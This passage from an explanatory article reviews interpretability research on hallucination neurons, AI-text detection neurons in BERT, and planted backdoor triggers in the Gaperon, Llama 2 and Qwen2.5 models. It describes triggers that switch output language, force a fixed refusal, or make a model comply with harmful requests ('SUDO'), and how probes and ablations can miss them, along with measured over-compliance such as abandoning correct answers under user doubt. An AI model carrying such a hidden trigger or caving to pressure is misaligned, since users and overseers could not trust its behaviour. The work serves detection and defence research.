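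The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with the values those neurons had on the alternative prompts, and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same area | Drop on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
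| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language neurons were the most selective. When the researchers disabled them, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason.

Shared vocabulary might explain part of this, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This result suggests that the divisions between kinds of reasoning depend on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in many other ways. The comparison is less informative about the language division, because GPT-2 has it too.

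## Hallucination neurons and whether the selection is unique

The inputs in the grammar experiments were easy to sort because it is obvious whether a noun is plural. Hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false, are harder to sort because a model may answer one trivia question correctly and make up the answer to a similar one. Neurons that respond differently in these two cases could be used to detect hallucinations, and could possibly be switched off to reduce them.

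Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucinations in six language models. Later researchers mostly agree that small sets of neurons can do this, but they question whether those particular neurons are special.

### From trivia questions to a handful of neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten responses to each question. To exclude lucky guesses and occasional slips, they kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out cases where it declined to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the actual answer, because a phrase like "The answer is" is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

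The questions in the two groups are not matched pairs. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects, so a neuron that responds to rare names might also separate the groups.

For each neuron, the researchers measured

contribution = |a·w| / |y|

where a is the neuron's activation, w is its list of outgoing weights, y is the MLP's total output, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. For example, a neuron that adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5, to an output of length 50 has a contribution of 0.1. The inert unit h4 from the worked example would score zero. But this measure ignores the direction of the contribution and, unlike gradient attribution, doesn't consider whether later layers use it.

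The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer words and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact would therefore not help the probe make this distinction.

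Because there were far more neurons than examples, the researchers restricted the probe by minimising

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + ...)

where the w's are now the probe's weights, one per neuron. The second term is an L1 penalty, and it sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

The table gives the accuracy of these probes on new questions. The numbers in brackets are for probes that used the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, where any confident answer is a hallucination.

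| Model | Neurons kept per million | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
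| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 per million is only about nine neurons. These nine did worse than chance on invented subjects, but in every other case the H-neurons did better than the random neurons, usually by more than ten percentage points.

### Over-compliance and pre-training

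Gao and colleagues suspected that models hallucinate partly because they are too eager to give the user an answer. If the H-neurons carry this tendency, changing their activations should affect other kinds of compliance too. The researchers multiplied the activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models:

- answered questions with false premises, such as one about the feathers of cats;
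- followed false information in the prompt;
- dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt;
- gave harmful information in response to prompts designed to get past their safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the multiplier on all four tests, and more steeply in the smaller models. The rise wasn't always smooth: in Gemma 3 4B, for example, amplifying the neurons first made the model more likely to give in to doubt and then less likely. The second test is a questionable measure of over-compliance, because its prompt asks the model to answer from the text provided, so a model that does this is following instructions. Nguyen's replication on Gemma 3 4B, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, also found an effect on compliance, along with flaws in the standard ways of measuring it.

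To find out when the neurons acquired this role, Gao and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to the base models (the versions before instruction training). The probes still ranked wrong answers above correct ones much more often than chance. Instruction training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. These results are good evidence that the predictive signal arises in pre-training. They are weaker evidence that over-compliance does too, because the researchers ran the scaling experiments only on the instruction-trained models.

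### Two neurons with the same signal

An L1 penalty works well for getting a short list of neurons, but which neurons make the list can be almost arbitrary. Suppose neurons A and B both contribute 1 on every wrong answer and 0 on every correct one, and the probe needs a gap of 2 between the groups. Any two weights that add up to 2 will produce that gap. The table compares the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights.

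| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the choice among them depends on details of the software. The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results for any set of variables that includes two identical ones.

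Real neurons are rarely identical, but a small difference between them makes the L1 choice more extreme. Suppose B contributes 1.01 on wrong answers instead of 1. B alone then needs a weight of 1.98, which has a slightly smaller L1 penalty than a weight of 2 on A, so B gets all the weight. With a different sample of questions, A might be the one at 1.01, and the result would reverse. With an L2 penalty, the small difference would barely change the weights, giving A 0.99 and B 1.00.

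Zou and Hastie's solution, the elastic net, uses both penalties at once. It still sets many weights to zero, but it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together.

### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this had happened with H-neurons. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). Unlike the original study, they counted refusals as wrong answers, so their "hallucinated" group may include cases where the model admitted that it didn't know.

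Between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons still predicted hallucinations, with AUCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open in Gemma, and slightly lower AUCs in MedGemma.

The researchers used three of the checks to examine how the selection behaved within each dataset. For TriviaQA, they ran these checks on a second Gemma experiment, in which ten neurons had been selected.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
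|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons strongly correlated with an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average similarity of the sets chosen from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The first row counts selected neurons whose correlation with at least one unselected neuron was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had such a partner, so most of them could represent a larger group. However, each neuron had almost 350,000 potential partners, which makes a strong correlation easier to find by chance.

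For the second row, the researchers drew five new training sets at random from the original data, selected neurons from each, and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share six or seven. That is far more than random sets would share, but about a third of the list still changes when the data changes slightly.

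The third row is what we would expect from the two-neuron example. When the penalty favors spreading weight across correlated neurons, most of the neurons that L1 selected no longer stand out.

Another check compared the lists across datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists had four neurons in common, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists had one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists had none. No neuron was on all three. Yet the NQ-Open probe ranked wrong BioASQ answers above correct ones with an AUC of 0.81, so different neurons seem to carry much the same information. (The probe's threshold didn't carry over, and its yes-or-no verdicts on BioASQ were barely better than guessing.)

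### Does switching them off reduce hallucination?

Finally, Cavus and colleagues tested the selected neurons' causal effect by setting them to zero and measuring the share of questions that the model answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | H-neurons at zero | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

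They conclude that the H-neurons have a small causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. In both models, the H-neurons lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with the unmodified model, and accuracy was lower than with random neurons. But in Gemma the H-neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than the random neurons did, and in MedGemma the random neurons raised accuracy by more than the H-neurons lowered it.

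Suppressing "hallucination neurons" made the answers worse. This could happen if the neurons make a model more willing to guess, because some guesses are correct and refusals don't count as correct answers. General damage to the model would also make its answers worse, and Cavus and colleagues did not check for this by testing its other abilities.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, zeroed H-neurons in three models and found that the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Tripling the activations had no larger effect. These results don't contradict the original scaling experiments, which measured compliance rather than the rate of factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the neurons as markers of hallucination, not a means of controlling it. Detection without control also occurs in backdoored language models.

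Vaddi and Vaddi also tested prediction on a wider range of tasks. Their probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other kinds. The tasks included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, and every wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Missing a security flaw is a different kind of error from making up trivia, so it isn't surprising that the same neurons don't respond to both.

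### What "localised" can still mean

There is good evidence that hallucinations are "localised" in the sense that a few neurons are enough to predict them, at least for factual questions similar to those in the training data. "Localised" could also mean that the signal is in a limited part of the network and the selected neurons are a sample of it, which is roughly how Cavus and colleagues interpret their results. The overlaps between lists support this interpretation, since two random lists of this length would almost never share even one neuron. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, but nobody has yet tested it on its own.

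In its strongest sense, "hallucination neurons" means that these neurons, and no others, carry the signal. The correlations between neurons and the changes in which ones are selected are evidence against this. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons from the candidates and retrain the probe. If a second set predicted hallucinations just as well, the first set would not be unique. Ablating only the selected neurons may also understate the importance of the groups they belong to, because the correlated neurons are left intact.

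Repeating the selection and keeping only the neurons that recur can give a more reliable list. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, did this for invented academic references in Qwen2.5-32B. They ran an elastic net on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of these runs. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, such as the title or author names. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met that threshold.

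The researchers then changed the activations of the title neurons. Quadrupling them lowered the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, and zeroing them raised it to 82.8%. Quadrupling also reduced correct author lists to zero and damaged every other part of the reference. The researchers didn't try quadrupling random neurons, so the drop in correct titles may reflect general disruption. The improvement from zeroing is more interesting, because zeroing random neurons made titles worse. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of 6.5 percentage points could easily be noise.

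### AI-written text in a frozen BERT

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) measured the stability of L1 selection in more detail. BERT is an older transformer that reads text but isn't designed to write it. The researchers left its weights unchanged and looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. For each of the six, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by people.

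BERT has a CLS token, like the vision transformers described earlier. The researchers recorded the token's 768 activation values after each of the 12 layers. They call the resulting 9,216 values neurons, although these are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons like those in the hallucination studies.

They ran the selection 15 times for each language model, using different portions of the data. For GPT-4 text, an average run selected 74 neurons. The 15 runs selected 106 different neurons in total, of which 60 appeared in at least 12 runs. The average Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.76. GPT-2 text gave the least stable result, with 60 recurring neurons out of 146 and a similarity of 0.67.

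These selections were more stable than most in the hallucination study, probably in part because there were more examples and far fewer candidates. With only 1,000 texts and the same penalty, the similarity for GPT-4 fell to 0.43. Two runs from the same five-way split also shared three-quarters of their training texts, because each used four-fifths of all the texts.

Even perfect stability wouldn't show that the selection is unique. In the two-neuron example, a large enough sample would reliably show that B contributes 1.01 and A only 1, so the method would select B every time, although A is almost as good.

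A comparison with another selection method suggests that something like this happened. Blicharz and Grunwald also assessed each neuron separately and kept those with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3. For GPT-2 text, the two methods selected 85 and 86 neurons on average, but the reported similarity of 0.096 means that they shared only about 15. For GPT-4 text, the similarity was also low, at 0.127, but mainly because the AUC method selected 491 neurons, including roughly 64 of the 74 that the L1 method selected.

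The recurring neurons contain a lot of information. A new probe that used only the 60 recurring neurons for GPT-4 text was 97.2% accurate, compared with 98.8% for a probe that used all 9,216. But when the researchers kept the full probe and replaced a run's selected neurons with their average values, its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, because the other neurons made up for the loss.

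Blicharz and Grunwald then patched the selected neurons in both directions, always between texts of the same type, such as two news articles. The table shows how often this changed the full probe's classification, with the figures for random sets of the same size in brackets.

| AI text written by | AI activations copied into human text | Human activations copied into AI text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% (0.08%) | 0.65% (0.07%) |
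| GPT-2 | 3.13% (0.32%) | 2.41% (0.33%) |
| Cohere's Command | 8.15% (0.79%) | 5.74% (0.77%) |

Across all six language models, the selected neurons changed the verdict 10 to 16 times as often as random ones in the first direction and 7 to 12 times as often in the second. The researchers call the neurons sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, but that seems too strong because about 99% of the verdicts for GPT-4 stayed the same.

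The low rates make sense given how a linear probe works. Its score is a weighted sum, so patching a set of neurons changes the score by

Σ wᵢ (donor activationᵢ − original activationᵢ)

with the sum running over the patched neurons only. As an invented example, suppose the probe labels a text as AI-written if its score is above zero, and patching adds 2. A human text that scored −6 moves to −4 and keeps its label, while one that scored −1 moves to 1 and changes. The probe was least accurate on Command's text (90.5%), which suggests that more of those texts were near the threshold.

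These tests measure the probe's predictions, since BERT itself never classifies a text as human or AI-written. Blicharz and Grunwald also edited stored activations instead of running BERT again, so changing an activation from layer 3 had no effect on layer 4. The patching shows which activations the probe relies on, but it doesn't test whether BERT uses them.

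## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

Blicharz and Grunwald could change only a probe's classifications, but a backdoored language model also has behaviour that researchers can test. The Gaperon models suit this because their backdoors are harmless and reliable, and the models are free to download. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and three others make them switch to German.

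*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Inria, a French research institute, on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, though later papers call the smallest one 1B. For each trigger, the researchers added 25,600 texts that begin in English, contain the trigger, and continue in that trigger's target language. Each text appeared only once during training. The researchers then put the triggers into 1,000 new documents and counted how often the models switched languages.

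| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

In 2026, members of the same group published three studies of how the triggers work. The studies use the same models and build on one another, so they are more like one investigation than three independent confirmations.

### Real triggers against fake ones

An English prompt with the trigger removed is a poor normal input for the comparison. It is shorter and contains no Latin, so a unit that responded to any Latin would look like a trigger detector. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, February 2026) therefore uses ten made-up Latin triggers for each real one, with the same number of tokens in each word.

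Their prompts were the first 20 to 100 words of an English web page, followed by a real or a fake trigger. They translated the rest of the page into the target language and measured how likely the model was to produce the translation's first token. They then copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and calculated

Δ = log p(patched) − log p(unpatched)

where p is the probability of that token. If a patch raises the probability from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3.

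Patching one layer and one token position at a time showed that the models combine information about the trigger at its last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. In the 24B model this happens in the first four to seven layers, about as early as in the smaller models, even though it has more layers. The one exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose signal formed at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the last token around layer 12.

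### Heads that also carry ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues also wanted to know whether a trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French or German. This required a second contrast, without triggers, between prompts in the target language and prompts in English. For French, they ranked the heads in two ways:

- trigger heads have average activations on real-trigger prompts that make French more likely when copied into a fake-trigger run;
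- language heads have average activations on French prompts that make French more likely when copied into a run on an English prompt.

They took the top ten heads from each ranking and compared the lists by Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either). The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

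Much the same heads came up for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the language heads are not a by-product of the backdoors. The most strongly shared head in each model also had similar average outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Their cosine similarity was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of creating a separate circuit.

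This is good evidence about how the circuit produces French, but little evidence about how it recognises the trigger. Both rankings are based on how much each head raises the probability of a French word, so any head that helps to write French can appear in both. Most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, well after the layers where the trigger signal forms. Processing ordinary French text also doesn't require recognising these particular Latin phrases, so some of the components that recognise them are probably specific to the backdoor.

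Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For German, removing these heads raised perplexity more than removing random ones, with or without the trigger. For French, it made no noticeable difference in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that these models saw so much French in training that other heads can do the same work, which would make this another either-or circuit.

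### How nine tokens become one signal

In May 2026, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The trigger has three words, here called A, B and C, each three tokens long. The researchers first changed the order of the words.

| Word order | How often the model switches |
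|---|---|
| A B C (the planted trigger) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Every order of the trigger words works almost as well as the original except the complete reversal. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words weakens the trigger much more. On a slightly different measure, the model favoured French over English for the next word in 98% of prompts with the intact trigger, but in only 12% of those with shuffled tokens. The backdoor therefore needs the right words but usually not the right order. As with (1, 0, 2, 0) in the worked example, inputs other than the planted trigger also set off the behaviour.

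To trace the signal, Kulumba and colleagues measured the average logit of some common French tokens minus the average logit of some English ones. They ran each prompt once with the trigger intact and once with random noise in place of the trigger's token representations. They then restored one activation at a time from the intact run and calculated

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

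where each term is the French-minus-English difference in that run. The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring a component brought the difference up to 3.1, its recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

The papers number layers from 0, so the last of the 8B model's 32 layers is layer 31. The signal reaches the trigger's last token over layers 3 to 7. Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and none recovered more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest heads accounted for about 20% to 25% in total. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

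This arrangement may explain the word-order results. Different heads could recognise different words and add their results to the residual stream at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the trigger could work with its words in almost any order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that a complete reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't set up to handle, but they did not test this.

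The MLP in the last layer recovered the most of any component, about 62% of the effect. The attention in layer 17 came next at 22%, but its effect varied a lot between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues had also found a head in layer 17 that mattered for both triggers. However, switching off that layer's attention did not reliably stop the language switch, and the attention's role is still unclear.

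### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the model represents the text as French as soon as it has recognised the trigger. They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of translated sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. In the middle and late layers, they mostly classified prompts with the trigger as English, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. The classification changed to French at the very end.

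The signal was still in those layers. When the researchers corrupted the activations at the last position in any one layer, the model stopped favouring French. A defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss this backdoor.

A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might still detect the signal easily. These probes learned to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and their training data didn't include the trigger.

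The paper describes the signal as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's French direction, but Kulumba and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. They calculated a French-minus-English direction from each of the 30 sentence pairs, and the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there was no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. Near-orthogonality would also be weak evidence of anything special, because two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. It is safer to conclude only that the signal affects the output and that language probes don't detect it.

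Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a bottleneck, because corrupting it at any layer stops the backdoor. This is almost inevitable in the final layers, because the model predicts the next word from that position. The result is more informative in the early and middle layers, where later heads could in principle read the trigger again from its earlier tokens but didn't restore the behaviour. However, the last position also carries everything else the model needs to continue the text, so corrupting it can produce nonsense.

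The layer at which the trigger seems to arrive also depends partly on what replaces it. With noise in place of the trigger, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in 6 of 10 test cases. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words instead of noise. From layer 7 onwards, the recovery figures they compared agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with the noise baseline and 47% with the English words, apparently because the noise had disrupted the heads that would have passed the restored signal on.

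### Why translation requests are in the contrast set

Since corrupting the whole bottleneck damages the model, the next question was whether a small part of the activations there carries the trigger signal. In September, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such a part in the 1B and 8B models. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, on the outputs of attention heads, and on the outputs of MLPs. They then compared the SAEs' features on three groups of text:

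- 5,000 English prompts that end with a trigger ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German);
- 10,000 ordinary requests for a translation into the target language;
- 100,000 documents from the models' training mixture, without any that contained a trigger.

The comparison includes translation requests because a prompt with the French trigger differs from ordinary text in two ways: it contains the trigger, and the model is about to write French. The table shows how three hypothetical features would respond.

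| Feature responds to | Prompts with the trigger | Translation requests | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| An upcoming switch to French | Active | Active | Rarely active |
| Latin phrases in general | Active | Inactive | Rarely active |

If ordinary text were the only control in the contrast set, a feature for an upcoming switch to French could be mistaken for a trigger detector. The translation requests rule out that feature, but not a feature for Latin phrases. Ruling that out would require something like Lasnier and colleagues' fake triggers.

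This gap may matter because some of the best detectors responded to both triggers. In the SAE that gave the strongest results for French, the same feature was the leading detector of both the French and German triggers, so it can't determine which language the model uses. The two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare in the 8B model, but in none of the 10 they could compare in the 1B model. In the earlier study, the overlap between the two triggers' attention heads also increased with model size, from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 and 0.43 in the larger ones.

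Antoun and colleagues ranked the features by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a feature's activations that occur on flagged prompts, and recall (R), the share of flagged prompts on which the feature is active.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When flagged inputs are rare, F1 is a much stricter test than AUC. The ordinary documents contain about 100 million tokens, so a feature that is active on all 5,000 flagged prompts and also on 5,000 ordinary tokens has a false alarm on only one ordinary token in 20,000. Its AUC would be above 0.9999. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

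### Perfect detectors with no effect

Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the detectors affect the output. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, leaving out up to ten of the leading features. Because the reconstruction may break the backdoor by itself, they used the full reconstruction as the baseline and counted a result only if the model still switched language at least half the time under that baseline. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger, at four strengths. Both tests used 100 prompts and a program that identifies the language of a text.

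These are the results for the French trigger from three SAEs at layer 15 of the 8B model. The last three columns give the share of outputs in French.

| SAE trained on | F1 of best detector | After steering | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MLP | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The attention feature identifies flagged prompts perfectly, to three decimal places, but is useless for controlling the model. Removing residual-stream features almost completely stops the switch to French. After the removal, 89% of the outputs are in English, so it restores the normal language rather than producing gibberish.

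The earlier circuit study helps explain the difference. By layer 15, the attention heads in layers 3 to 7 have already written the trigger signal into the residual stream, where later layers can use it. The attention in layer 15 may add another trace of the trigger, which its SAE detects. To use invented numbers, if the stream already holds a signal of 10 and layer 15 adds 0.2, removing that addition only lowers the total from 10.2 to 10.

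Attention must bring the parts of the trigger together somewhere, so these results don't show that it is unimportant to the backdoor. Repeating the test in layers 3 to 7 would be natural, but Antoun and colleagues trained attention SAEs for the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26.

The residual-stream results also depended on the SAE. Antoun and colleagues trained four versions at layer 15, and all had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.998 for the French trigger. One version with a larger dictionary reached only 0.04 in the steering test, and ablation lowered the French rate from 0.89 to 0.28. With two others, the reconstruction alone eliminated the French output, so the researchers couldn't test ablation. The 0.89 for steering is therefore the best of several attempts. SAEs with another design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, also reached an F1 of 1.000 at this layer, but steering never produced French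 more than 2% of the time.

### Suppressing German and inducing it

For the German trigger, ablation with the same residual-stream SAE lowered the share of German outputs from 92% to zero, but steering never produced any German. In a separate series of SAEs covering almost every layer, steering towards German worked on at most 1% of prompts in either model, whereas steering towards French reached 54% at layer 22 of the 8B model. The best German result from any SAE whose training data included the triggers was 24%, in the 1B model.

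Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. A single direction might be enough to disrupt German output but not to start it. Another of their experiments makes this explanation less convincing. They trained SAEs on text without triggers, and one had a residual-stream feature at layer 15 that made the 8B model write German on 93% of prompts. One direction can evidently start German output. The trigger-exposed SAEs may not have learned such a direction, or the ranking may have missed it by favouring features that respond to the trigger.

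Antoun and colleagues also used the SAEs without triggers to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The imitation was incomplete, because they still used flagged prompts to rank the features. At layer 15 the best detectors had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. Steering with a different feature produced French on 91% of prompts.

Ablation was a problem with the SAEs that worked best for steering, because their reconstruction alone reduced switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. These SAEs had learned directions for writing French and German but did not preserve the signal connecting the trigger to those directions. Someone ablating a feature in such an SAE could easily mistake the loss of the backdoor for an effect of the ablation.

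At layer 26 the pattern was reversed. The best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but ablating the leading features lowered French output from 75% to 39% and German output from 92% to 39%. A search that kept only near-perfect detectors would have discarded these features.

Including more triggers in the SAE's training data improved detection and usually suppression. Antoun and colleagues compared SAEs trained on text with triggers in about 0.02% of examples with SAEs trained on text with triggers in about 1%. At layer 15, the higher trigger rate raised the best F1 for French from 0.946 to 1.000, and the largest reduction in French output from ablation rose from 38 to 79 percentage points. Steering did not improve, going from 95% to 89%.

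### The last layer and the largest model

At layer 31, after the last MLP has turned the signal into a preference for French words, the best French feature was active on 95% of flagged prompts, but its precision was only 19%, giving an F1 of 0.32. The feature mainly promoted common French function words, so it seems to represent that the model is about to write French, whatever the reason.

On 92% of the prompts tested, gradient attribution also placed the feature among the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the choice between French and English. Yet steering with any of the leading features at this layer produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating them raised the French rate slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77, instead of lowering it. An estimate for a single prediction can't establish that removing the feature will change the language of a whole passage, particularly if other parts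 of the activations support the same choice.

The researchers also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably, so it is unknown whether the split between detecting and controlling is the same at that size. The earlier head comparison included the 24B model, but only the 8B model has had a full circuit analysis. Another model family, Apertus, was a possible comparison because its developers had planted a trigger meant to produce German replies. Antoun and colleagues couldn't get it to work reliably, perhaps because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

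### A backdoor in 3% of the heads

In Gaperon, many attention heads seem to contribute to recognising the trigger, each with a small effect. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, presented by Yu, Zhou and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a much more localised mechanism. Removing about 3% of a model's attention heads lowered the success rate of a backdoor by more than 90%.

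An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), gives the details. The researchers took Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already trained to follow instructions, and planted backdoors by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger. They tested three backdoors:

- in a news classifier, a trigger sentence changed the label "World" to "Sports";
- the phrase "Current year: 2024" produced a fixed refusal;
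- the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests.

They averaged each attention head's activation over prompts containing the trigger, copied that average into runs on normal prompts, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the backdoor's output. They then set the activations of the highest-ranked heads to zero together.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
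|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, harmful requests | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Removing 32 heads, or about 3% of the total, produced the reported reduction of more than 90% in two of the six cases. In Qwen2.5 the reductions were much smaller, and the fixed refusal worked better with 32 heads removed than with 16.

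Even some of these reductions are misleading. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, reproduced the ablations for the fixed refusal. The original scoring counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact refusal it had learned. In Llama 2, with 32 heads removed, many outputs began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", so they were counted as failed attacks. When the post used another model to judge whether the answers were any good, the backdoor's success rate was about 99%, compared with 65% by the original scoring. The ablations also made both models refuse some harmless requests and give more wrong answers on prompts without the trigger.

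The post didn't test the other two backdoors, so it doesn't challenge the two strongest results. But a drop in attack success rate can come from general damage to the model, and Yu and colleagues don't report how the ablated models performed on normal inputs. Their ablation table also doesn't include a comparison with 32 random heads. In Gaperon, an ablation at least had to return the model to English to count as successful.

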